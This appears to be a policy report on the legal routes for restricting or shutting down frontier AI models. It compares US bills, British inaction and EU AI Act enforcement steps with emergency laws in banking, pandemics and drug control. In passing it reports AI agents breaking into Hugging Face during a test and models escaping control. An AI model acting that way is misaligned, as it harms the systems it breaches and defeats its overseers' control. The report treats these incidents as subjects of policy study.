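Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Under a floor, though, companies would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

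A faster vote in Congress wouldn't have settled any of this, and it might have lengthened the delay in the states. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress had passed it within a week, much of what California drafted in November would probably have been unlawful.

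### Opposition in the White House and the industry

Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and argued that new powers are unnecessary because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The order that took Fable 5 offline in June partly supports this argument, though the order's legal basis was doubtful. Johnson said that the companies "can self-police", and that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its lead over China. Roll Call reported that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei's call to slow AI development.

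The White House has also opposed state bills, including one from its own party. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A committee approved it with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia won a Senate seat in November and plans to reintroduce the proposal.

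The effect of industry lobbying is harder to assess, because a politician who votes as a company wishes may have agreed with it anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reports that technology companies spent millions on lobbying in the state and threatened to leave it. Newsom then vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Activists saw the veto as a sign that the pressure had worked, but Newsom said he feared the bill would keep minors from using AI tools at all.

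The companies sometimes lose. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the trade group had asked for a veto, and only one senator voted to keep the ten-year ban on state laws. Not all of the companies oppose regulation. OpenAI's June framework asked Congress to require testing of frontier models before release, but it also proposed preempting state laws and gave the testers no power to block a launch.

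Comparing the AI Kill Switch Act with other measures helps show how much of the delay comes from procedure and how much from unwillingness. In September 2026 senators introduced an energy permitting bill that partly concerns data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to move it forward. Restrictions on selling AI chips to China also gained momentum in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Neither measure had become law by the end of the month, but both got much further than the AI Kill Switch Act did in the same weeks and under the same rules.

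Voters may change some politicians' minds. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The figure doesn't separate worries about dangerous models from anger about electricity bills, so it is weak evidence of demand for a shutdown law.

### Britain, which has no bill

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces fewer obstacles than a US president because it controls most of the parliamentary timetable and doesn't have to deal with a filibuster or fifty state legislatures. Yet Britain did not have a frontier AI law well before the United States did, which suggests that procedure is not the main cause of delay.

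Britain's Labour government under Keir Starmer promised comprehensive AI legislation but never introduced it, and there has been no progress under his successor, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government has also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models. A lack of information doesn't explain this inaction, since the country's AI Security Institute tests major American models before their release.

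In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the most ambitious proposal in parliament, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security by neutralising or getting around the relevant human authorities. The government doesn't support it, and private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

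In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that officials are considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, alongside a cybersecurity bill already in the House of Lords. Using an existing bill could save a year or more. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals or power companies.

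Ministers may have reasons for waiting. Most frontier developers are American, and a British shutdown order might achieve little if the model kept running elsewhere. *Judgment Day*, an article from a law firm, argues that shutdown powers need international agreement for this reason. Either way, a faster parliamentary procedure won't help until the government has a bill to introduce.

### Does slow lawmaking prevent bad law?

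There is a serious argument for Johnson's remark that Congress can't rush AI legislation. Laws are hard to repeal, and companies make expensive plans around them. Committees and public comments let experts find mistakes before a law or rule takes effect. Khan adds that consultation makes rules more predictable and keeps an agency from quietly changing them to suit the companies it regulates. This danger is greater with frontier AI because the companies know far more about their models than officials do.

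The FRONTIER Act changed a great deal while it was pending. The June draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. By November, Trahan wanted to protect the stronger state laws and add audits for recursive self-improvement. Safety advocates would say the bill improved over those five months. Companies that wanted a single national standard would say it got worse, so the example supports slow lawmaking only for people who prefer the later version.

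The AI Kill Switch Act is better evidence against haste, because its flaw doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Its sponsors introduced it in the week of the Hugging Face disclosure, citing the danger of systems that escape control. But its exemption for structured testing could have excluded that breach, just as it might have excluded the Medicare breach. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. If Congress had passed the bill in July, it might not have covered the kind of incident then in the news.

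Delay prevents mistakes like this only if somebody uses the time to look for them. CISA's 1,200 participants could tell the agency what was wrong with its proposal, but nobody improved the rule while the meetings were on hold for months until the department got its funding. House members campaigning in October weren't correcting bills. The AI Kill Switch Act still had the same gap in late November, four months after its introduction.

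## Did writing powers in advance make the European Union faster?

The European Union had a law on frontier AI, the AI Act, before the incidents of 2026. The Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforceable powers over AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first used those powers about three weeks after they began, and so far it has only asked questions. It could order a model off the European market, within days if it had to, but almost none of the steps leading to such an order has a deadline.

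### Five years to get the powers

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a wider class than frontier models. Its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable and widespread enough to do harm across the EU.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
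| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before August 2025 | 75 |

The 63 months don't measure a response delay, because the proposal wasn't a response to a warning about frontier AI. It came 19 months before ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules later. A 2023 Council of the EU document describes one plan that would have identified the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them and their number of business users. If the EU had finished the law in two years, the law would probably have left out the models that now cause the most concern.

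The final year of waiting is harder to defend. Developers had duties from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another 12 months. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, was to spend that year helping developers comply, according to the EU news site EUbusiness. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the change on 2 August 2026 as a move from informal engagement to the power to compel.

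Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that year. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about the model without getting access to it, and that a spokesman wouldn't say whether the Commission had asked for access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model under a voluntary arrangement. But OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

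The Commission was also late with its own procedural rules. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was still drafting them in December 2025. In April 2026 the technology trade group CCIA Europe (2026) asked for "significant improvements" to the draft. The final rules came into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), eight days after the powers they govern. The Commission could still request information during those eight days, but it would have had no detailed procedure for evaluating a model.

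### Three weeks to use them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after the powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

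According to Mondaq, one set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent testing and how they monitor a model after release. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The count of 30 companies in early press reports therefore overstates how many had to answer questions about safety.

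The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". In some EU procedures, a company can be fined for answering a simple request misleadingly, but not for ignoring it. Mondaq says this rule applies to AI systems, the products built on models, but that developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a request. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 91* supports this, since it says the developer "shall supply the information requested". The requests were therefore probably binding, but they only required answers, and the models kept running.

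The Commission sent its requests 34 days after OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had no power to send them for the first 12 of those days. In Washington, Senator Hawley had opened his inquiry within 52 days without any frontier AI law. Having a law ready doesn't seem to save much time if the response is only an inquiry. The AI Act should matter more for orders, which a single senator can't issue.

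### From an alert to a recall

Articles 90 to 93 set out steps the Commission can take to get from a warning to an order. It doesn't have to take every step, and it can act without an alert.

| Step | Who decides | What it requires | What the company may contest | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A scientific panel, by majority | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Nothing specified | No deadline for the vote; then two weeks for the AI Office |
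| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | A need to check whether the company is complying | The deadline, by asking for an extension | Set case by case |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | The independence of outside experts | Access set case by case; no deadline for the evaluation |
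| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The measure itself, in a hearing | At least 10 working days for the hearing, unless urgent; no deadline for the decision |

The panel has 60 independent experts, so it needs 31 votes to issue an alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to describe the facts and give reasons, but the panel doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. Panel members can't demand documents from a developer themselves. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a member needs the support of a third of the panel to ask the AI Office to demand them, and the office can take two weeks to process the request. Gathering evidence for an alert could therefore take longer than handling the alert.

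Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to choose a measure or close the case. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it launches a measure. The Act's *Recital 163*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so the experts can't force it to act.

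When the Commission **requests information**, it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which also has no time limit.

The AI Office can begin an evaluation if a developer's answers are inadequate. After an alert, it can also evaluate a systemic-risk model without first sending questions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that it can't watch the test. If the Commission appoints outside experts, the developer may object that they aren't independent.

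The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three measures: steps to comply with certain duties, mitigation of a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can demand mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The text attaches no such condition to a recall, even though a recall is much more drastic, but a court might infer one. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of imposing its own measure.

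A company that refuses a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. According to a recital reproduced on the legal website Springlex, the company also gets the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on product safety. Article 18 requires officials to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally gives the company at least 10 working days to be heard. In an urgent case, officials can act first and hear the company soon afterwards. By contrast, Anthropic received no reasons with the American order that took Fable 5 offline in June.

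### The urgent route

The 2026 procedural rules gave the Commission a faster way to act when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a *prima facie* finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the company has broken the Act. It doesn't need an alert or an evaluation first.

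This resembles an emergency shutdown order, but it has two weaknesses. First, it requires an apparent breach as well as danger, so a developer that has followed every rule could argue that the Commission can't use the shortcut against it. However, the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough that officials could probably find an apparent breach in most serious cases. Second, the shortcut appears in rules the Commission adopted to implement the Act, not in Articles 90 to 93 of the Act itself. A company might argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the EU's legislators hadn't granted. Nobody has tested this in court. The provision also sets no end date for interim measures.

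### One alert, from vote to order

Suppose the scientific panel suspects that a model on sale in Europe can break into hospital networks, and the Commission eventually withdraws it. The table gives the shortest and longest times the rules permit, and the times in an invented case where officials work steadily.

| Step | Shortest | Longest | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel votes on an alert | Same day | **No deadline** | 5 days |
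| AI Office processes the alert | Same day | 14 days from a complete alert | 14 days |
| Company answers questions | Skipped | **No deadline** | 14 days |
| AI Office gets access and evaluates the model | Skipped | **No deadline** | 30 days |
| Commission hears the company | After the order | **No deadline** | 14 days |
| Commission decides | Same day | **No deadline** | 3 days |
| **Total** | **1 day** | **Unlimited** | **80 days** |

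The one-day total assumes that the case is urgent and that the panel already has convincing evidence. It also relies on the literal wording of Article 93, which doesn't require an evaluation before a withdrawal. If a court disagreed with that reading, the Commission would need the interim measures, and it would have to find a breach.

Only one step has a fixed maximum, which is two weeks, and the AI Office can restart that period by asking the panel for more information. If it asks on day 13, the alert no longer counts as complete, and the two weeks start again once the panel answers.

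In the invented case, if AI ability doubles every four months, it would grow by more than half in the 80 days between the vote and the order. A fixed deadline for the evaluation would limit this growth, but it might also make officials decide before they understood the model. The present rules leave the timing to the Commission, which can give a developer 24 hours or several weeks to provide access. This means the Commission breaks no rule by being slow, so the panel can't complain that it missed a deadline.

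A fine can come much later. The Commission must first give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case is in court.

### Questions, but no known order

By early December 2026, there was no public record of an alert, an evaluation under Article 92 or a restriction on any model. The panel could have sent an alert without the public knowing, because the rules on what it must publish don't mention alerts.

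The Commission did step up its questioning. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments where it could test models itself. A spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met the scientific panel to discuss the incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

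On 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI's admission, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed. The August questions had covered safety practices in general, so these may be the first formal questions about the incidents.

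Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but said that the Commission still didn't have full information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice don't help when a company doesn't know what its agents have done.

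Punto Informatico had described the October questioning as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step, so "inquiry" is the safer word. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

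The Commission may have a legal reason to go slowly. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, so some legal experts think the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official told journalists that the exemption ends when a model escapes and affects the EU market. That interpretation is sensible, but a company could challenge it. The American AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap.

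### Did the early start pay off?

The case for the EU's approach is that most of the delay came before the danger was serious. If the Commission had waited for the Hugging Face breach to propose a law, and every stage had taken as long as it did the first time, the law would have entered into force in October 2029. The enforcement powers would have begun in October 2031, nearly 16 doublings after the breach at a four-month doubling time. With the Act in place, the first requests came less than a fifth of a doubling after the powers began.

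This comparison makes the Act look better than it should. A frightened legislature would probably work faster, and the Commission has so far done nothing that required the Act's strongest powers. The Commission was also still waiting for its powers when Mythos Preview appeared. Even so, the Commission now has a statute written for AI models, while the US Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to stop one.

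Critics of advance legislation can point to the 2026 amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the first date moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028.

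The European Commission justified the changes by citing problems that companies and others had raised in consultations during 2025. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by doing so, and they may be slower to prepare next time.

The powers over general-purpose models began on schedule despite the postponement. The Omnibus also added bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that the EU would have delayed its response to frontier AI. It does show that a start date set in law holds only while a majority supports it. A power that officials hold in reserve may be less likely to be postponed than a duty that costs companies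 money immediately, because companies have less reason to lobby against the power.

The Omnibus also gives a better estimate of how fast the EU can legislate when it wants to. It became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, while the original Act took 39 months. If the courts decide that the Act doesn't cover models that escape from a test, amending it as fast as the Omnibus passed would still take two doublings.

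## What have emergency laws prepared in advance achieved in other fields?

The European Union hasn't yet used its AI powers to stop a model, so evidence on whether prepared laws save time must come from other fields. British officials needed 161 days to take over a failing bank when they had no law for it, and 62 hours to sell another when they did. But Parliament took only three of the 161 days to pass the missing law. Before COVID-19 reached Britain, officials had drafted an emergency bill for a different disease. American drug officials can ban a new substance within weeks, though one of their temporary bans lasted more than seven years.

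| | Banking Act 2009 (UK) | Coronavirus Act 2020 (UK) | Temporary drug scheduling (US, since 1984) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bank is failing or likely to fail, and no other rescue is likely in time | None for the Act as a whole, which Parliament passed during the emergency | An imminent hazard to public safety |
| Who decides | The Bank of England | Mostly ministers | The Drug Enforcement Administration |
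| Time taken | 62 hours for Silicon Valley Bank UK | 6 days to pass the Act | 43 days for the stimulants sold as "bath salts" |
| Time limit | None, since a sale is permanent | Two years for most powers | Two years, plus one |
| Later review | An independent valuation and a report to the Treasury | A vote every six months | The full scheduling procedure |

### Northern Rock, before the law existed

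Northern Rock, Britain's fifth largest mortgage lender, relied on money borrowed from other financial institutions. That money became scarce from August 2007. On 14 September Northern Rock announced an emergency loan from the Bank of England, and within days customers had withdrawn £4.6 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

The Treasury promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits, which it could do without a new statute. Letting the bank go into ordinary insolvency would have locked customers out of their savings for months. The government could not take the bank into public ownership because no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one.

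Officials had known about this gap for years. In 2004 they rehearsed the failure of a large financial institution and found that they had hardly considered who would deal with it or how. In 2005 they concluded that the law allowed them only to bail a bank out or let it fail. The Treasury gave the problem low priority because the economy was doing well, and did not publish its discussion paper until October 2007, a month after the run. The chairman of Parliament's spending watchdog said that the Treasury "must never again be so ill-prepared" in the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

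But the delay came mainly from the Treasury's five-month search for a private buyer, not from the missing law. When the Treasury gave up, ministers introduced a bill on 19 February 2008 that became law on 21 February (*Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*, 2008), and the government took over the bank the next day. *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC* (Johnstone, 2012) reports that MPs later blamed the Treasury for waiting too long. Officials had worried that nationalisation would damage Britain's reputation as a financial centre, and they would have had the same worry with a statute already in place. A standing law might have saved between three days and a few months.

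Parliament's speed had drawbacks. The Commons took the bill through all its main stages in a single day. The Lords voted to require an independent audit of the bank and to end its exemption from freedom of information law, but then dropped both demands.

But the Act's main power lapsed after a year, so the government had to replace it. The replacement, the Banking Act 2009, took 128 days from introduction to royal assent, and the *Banking Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) list nine days of committee work in the Commons. Passing a temporary law quickly and then writing a better one seems a reasonable compromise.

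A law prepared in advance may save more time elsewhere than in Britain, where Parliament can already pass bills quickly. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists bills that Parliament has rushed through since 1974, most of which passed the Commons in one day. The US Congress can rarely move that fast because of the filibuster and its divided chambers.

### Two banks after the law

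The next test came seven months after the takeover of Northern Rock, when the financial regulator decided on 27 September 2008 that Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, could no longer take deposits. By 29 September the Treasury had sold the bank's branches and savings accounts to Abbey National and taken the rest into public ownership. The National Audit Office calls the powers already in law "crucial" to this speed, but it also credits officials with monitoring the bank and researching possible buyers in advance. Much of the preparation therefore happened before those two days, just as the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview took longer than they appeared to.

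Silicon Valley Bank UK was the subsidiary of an American bank that collapsed in March 2023. The table covers the subsidiary's final weekend, using the Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) and the Treasury order *The Amendments of the Law (Resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited)* (2023).

| Time in the UK | Event | Hours since the parent's closure |
|---|---|---|
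| Friday 10 March, 5 p.m. | American regulators announce that they have closed the parent | 0 |
| Friday, 11 p.m. | The Bank of England says it intends to put the subsidiary into insolvency | 6 |
| Saturday and Sunday | Bidders come forward, and officials value the bank | 7 to 55 |
| Monday 13 March, 7 a.m. | The Bank of England transfers the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 | 62 |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The Treasury's order changing the law for the sale takes effect | 63 |
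| Monday, 3.30 p.m. | The Treasury lays its order before Parliament | 70.5 |

The law allowed the Bank of England to act only if Silicon Valley Bank UK was failing or likely to fail, and nothing else was reasonably likely to save it in time, according to *Updated special edition Silicon Valley Bank UK* (2023), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Bank of England also had to judge that using its powers served the public interest better than insolvency. It had to consult the Treasury and two regulators, but it didn't need a vote or a court order.

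The Bank of England initially planned an insolvency, which it announced on Friday night because, according to Freshfields' *Resolution re-imagined*, that was its preferred method for a bank of this size. When HSBC made a credible offer, officials could sell the bank instead because the Act gave them several tools, including sale to a private buyer, transfer to a temporary "bridge bank" and public ownership. A law that allowed only the planned response would have left customers with large deposits waiting for their money.

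Speed mattered more than in 2007, when Northern Rock lost about a fifth of its retail deposits in three days. Silicon Valley Bank UK's deposits fell by 30% in a single day. The bank's sale protected every depositor and used no public money.

The sale to HSBC still had drawbacks, and Parliament had little chance to question them beforehand. The government had to find a buyer by Monday, so it was in a poor position to bargain when HSBC made its offer conditional on an exemption from "ring-fencing" rules, which separate everyday banking from riskier business. Existing law allowed a four-year exemption, and the Treasury later made HSBC's indefinite.

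The owner also had little opportunity to object to losing a subsidiary with a book value of £1.4 billion. The law provided for checks after the sale instead. An independent valuer confirmed that holders of the bank's riskiest debt, which the Bank of England had wiped out, would also have got nothing in an insolvency. The Bank of England's *Statement on Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gave brief reasons on the day of the sale, and the Bank of England later answered questions from a committee of MPs. But the report that the Banking Act requires came out only on 6 November 2024, almost 20 months after the sale, when Siddiq (2024) announced it to Parliament in *Silicon Valley Bank UK*.

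The comparison with Northern Rock overstates how much the 2009 Act helped, because the second bank was less than a tenth the size of Northern Rock and a rich buyer wanted it. The Act made a weekend sale possible, but Northern Rock might still not have sold that quickly, because nobody could afford to buy it without public help.

### A bill for the wrong pandemic

Britain had a draft *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* by 21 January 2020, ten days before it confirmed its first COVID-19 cases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official investigation into the pandemic, published the draft's contents list in 2023. Work on the bill had begun by June 2019, the date of the inquiry's *Email from David Goulding regarding Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*.

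The draft became part of the basis for the Coronavirus Act. Ministers introduced the Act on 19 March 2020 and it became law on 25 March, 64 days after the date on the draft. The Act had 102 sections and 29 schedules, compared with 22 clauses and 7 schedules in the influenza bill, so the draft saved officials some of the drafting, though probably not most of it.

The draft was mainly about coping with large numbers of sick and dead people. It would have brought extra nurses onto the register, simplified the paperwork for deaths and released some prisoners early. Apart from closing schools and nurseries, it contained almost nothing to slow the spread of disease. Some of the draft was useful, and the nursing regulator opened its temporary register two days after the Act passed. Other parts weren't useful, such as the three schedules that would have loosened the law on mental health and mental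 capacity. Ministers never brought the Act's changes to mental health detention into force in England.

The most drastic measure of the period relied on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had updated in 2008, rather than on the Coronavirus Act. From 26 March, regulations under the 1984 Act confined people in England to their homes. The Act covers infection in general, so ministers could use it against a new virus. It let them act first and seek Parliament's approval within 28 days, not counting long breaks. The Commons approved the regulations on 4 May, 39 days after they began. Simon Dolan, a businessman, argued in court that the Act didn't permit a national lockdown. The Court of Appeal ruled against him in December 2020, long after the first lockdown had ended.

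The general legal power therefore adapted to COVID-19 better than the government's plans did. Those plans assumed influenza, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that influenza had topped the national list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, told the inquiry that this was a "blindspot" and blamed "groupthink" across the Western world. He also said that planners had given little thought to testing and isolating people (BBC, 2023).

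Mengesha and colleagues think governments could make the same mistake with AI, because even the most likely scenario probably won't unfold as predicted. They propose listing many scenarios and asking what officials would need to be able to do in each. An ability that helps in most of them, such as getting several agencies to act together, is worth funding first. Their ranking is only a demonstration, since they rated 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice.

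### Little scrutiny before or after

The influenza bill had never been public, and Parliament had never examined it, according to the Law Gazette. Parliament then had three sitting days to consider the much longer Act. Had the draft been public in 2019, outsiders might have asked why it did so little to slow infection. A committee of MPs has since recommended that governments write emergency bills and show them to Parliament before they need them.

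The Act's safeguards were a two-year sunset clause and a vote every six months. Wired-Gov's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid laws* (2022) reports the committee's complaint that the votes were "take it or leave it". An MP who objected to one power could remove it only by voting against the whole set.

The information MPs received was sometimes late and wrong. CVRO (2021), a group at the University of Birmingham that studied reviews of COVID-19 law, describes one case. On 22 March 2021, three days before MPs voted on renewing the Act, the government published a report saying that a power to keep fingerprints and DNA for longer was ending. MPs welcomed this and renewed the Act. On 19 April, while they were away, the government posted a correction saying that one of the two regulations made under that power would continue. A review can't do much to check a government that is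 also its main source of information. Later reformers wanted stricter rules. *Public health emergency powers and the rule of law*, in Solicitors Journal, describes a proposal for health emergency declarations to lapse after two months unless Parliament renews them.

### Banning a drug first and studying it later

American law places each controlled substance on one of five lists, called schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. Adding a substance by the full procedure requires a scientific review by the health department, an assessment of eight factors and a chance for objectors to be heard. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court said this typically took 6 to 12 months. Makers of illegal drugs could use that time to sell a slightly altered molecule that wasn't yet on any list.

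Congress created a shortcut in 1984. The attorney general may temporarily put a substance in Schedule I if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which now makes these decisions on the attorney general's behalf, considers three factors instead of eight: the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. It must publish a notice and wait at least 30 days before issuing the order. Since 2012, orders have been able to last up to two years, with one more year if the full procedure is under way.

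MDMA, or ecstasy, went through both procedures. The DEA proposed controlling it in July 1984 and didn't finish the full procedure until November 1986. In the meantime, it used the new emergency procedure, which took 31 days from the notice in May 1985 to the ban. But federal appeals courts later threw out MDMA prosecutions because the attorney general hadn't formally delegated the emergency power to the DEA.

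The Supreme Court upheld the shortcut itself in *Touby*. The defendants argued that Congress had handed too much of its power to the executive, but the Court pointed to the specific limits Congress had set. It also noted that people charged under a temporary order could still challenge it at their trial.

The waiting period also gives critics a chance to stop a mistake. On 31 August 2016 the DEA gave notice that it would ban the main active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. It withdrew the notice six weeks later, after protests from users and members of Congress. Anthropic had no such period before the order against Fable 5. However, 30 days would be far too long if a model were attacking hospitals.

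Officials can be slow to start using an emergency law even when it is already in place. In 2011 the DEA banned three stimulants sold as "bath salts" 43 days after giving notice in September. Calls to American poison centres about these products had been rising since 2010, so most of the delay came before the notice.

Temporary orders can also last a long time. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a class of chemicals related to fentanyl, an opioid, because chemists were making new variants faster than it could ban them one at a time. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The time limit forced legislators to vote, but the temporary ban lasted more than seven years.

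### Do disasters lead to agreements?

A single country's law can't stop a model that runs elsewhere. The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI geopolitics, studied when alarming events had led governments to make international agreements. It concentrated on four cases:

| Event | What helped or hindered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, US, 1979 | No harm abroad, and gaps that the US could fix alone | No treaty |
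| Nuclear disaster at Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Fallout across Europe, and an agency ready to draft treaties | Two binding conventions in five months |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A UN framework, substitute chemicals and American support | Montreal Protocol in two years |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | A disputed origin and rivalry between major powers | Binding pandemic agreement in 2025, without the US |

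It concluded from these that five conditions make an agreement more likely: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and a solution is available.

Chernobyl is the most persuasive case because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Creating such a body during the Cold War would probably have taken years. The ozone case shows that a short delay can be misleading. Scientists first warned of the danger in 1974, 13 years before the agreement, and the chemical industry held off regulation for ten of those years.

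The method can't show that all five conditions matter, because with only four main cases, one can always find a missing condition to explain a failure. The cases were also chosen partly because people in AI policy often mention them, and the outcomes were known before the conditions were settled. "Political alignment" is especially hard to separate from the result, since governments that sign a treaty have by definition agreed on something. Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear disaster of 2011, had the same severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency available, but produced only a non-binding plan. The study calls its findings a rough map, not a predictive model. It gives moderate support to the idea that existing institutions speed up agreement, and much weaker support to the other conditions.

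The study predicted that the causes of AI incidents would be hard to establish, but OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause of the Hugging Face incident within days. Both that incident and the Medicare breach crossed borders, but neither is known to have led to a binding international agreement, possibly because no institution was ready to write one or because the damage was small.

### What carries over to AI

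The lessons about drafting apply best to AI. A law on AI emergencies needs a decision-maker whose authority is beyond dispute, or it could fail as the MDMA ban did. It should offer several measures, because the planned one may not suit the emergency. It should define the danger by the harm, as the 1984 health law did, rather than by one expected scenario. If legislators review the law, they should be able to vote on each power separately.

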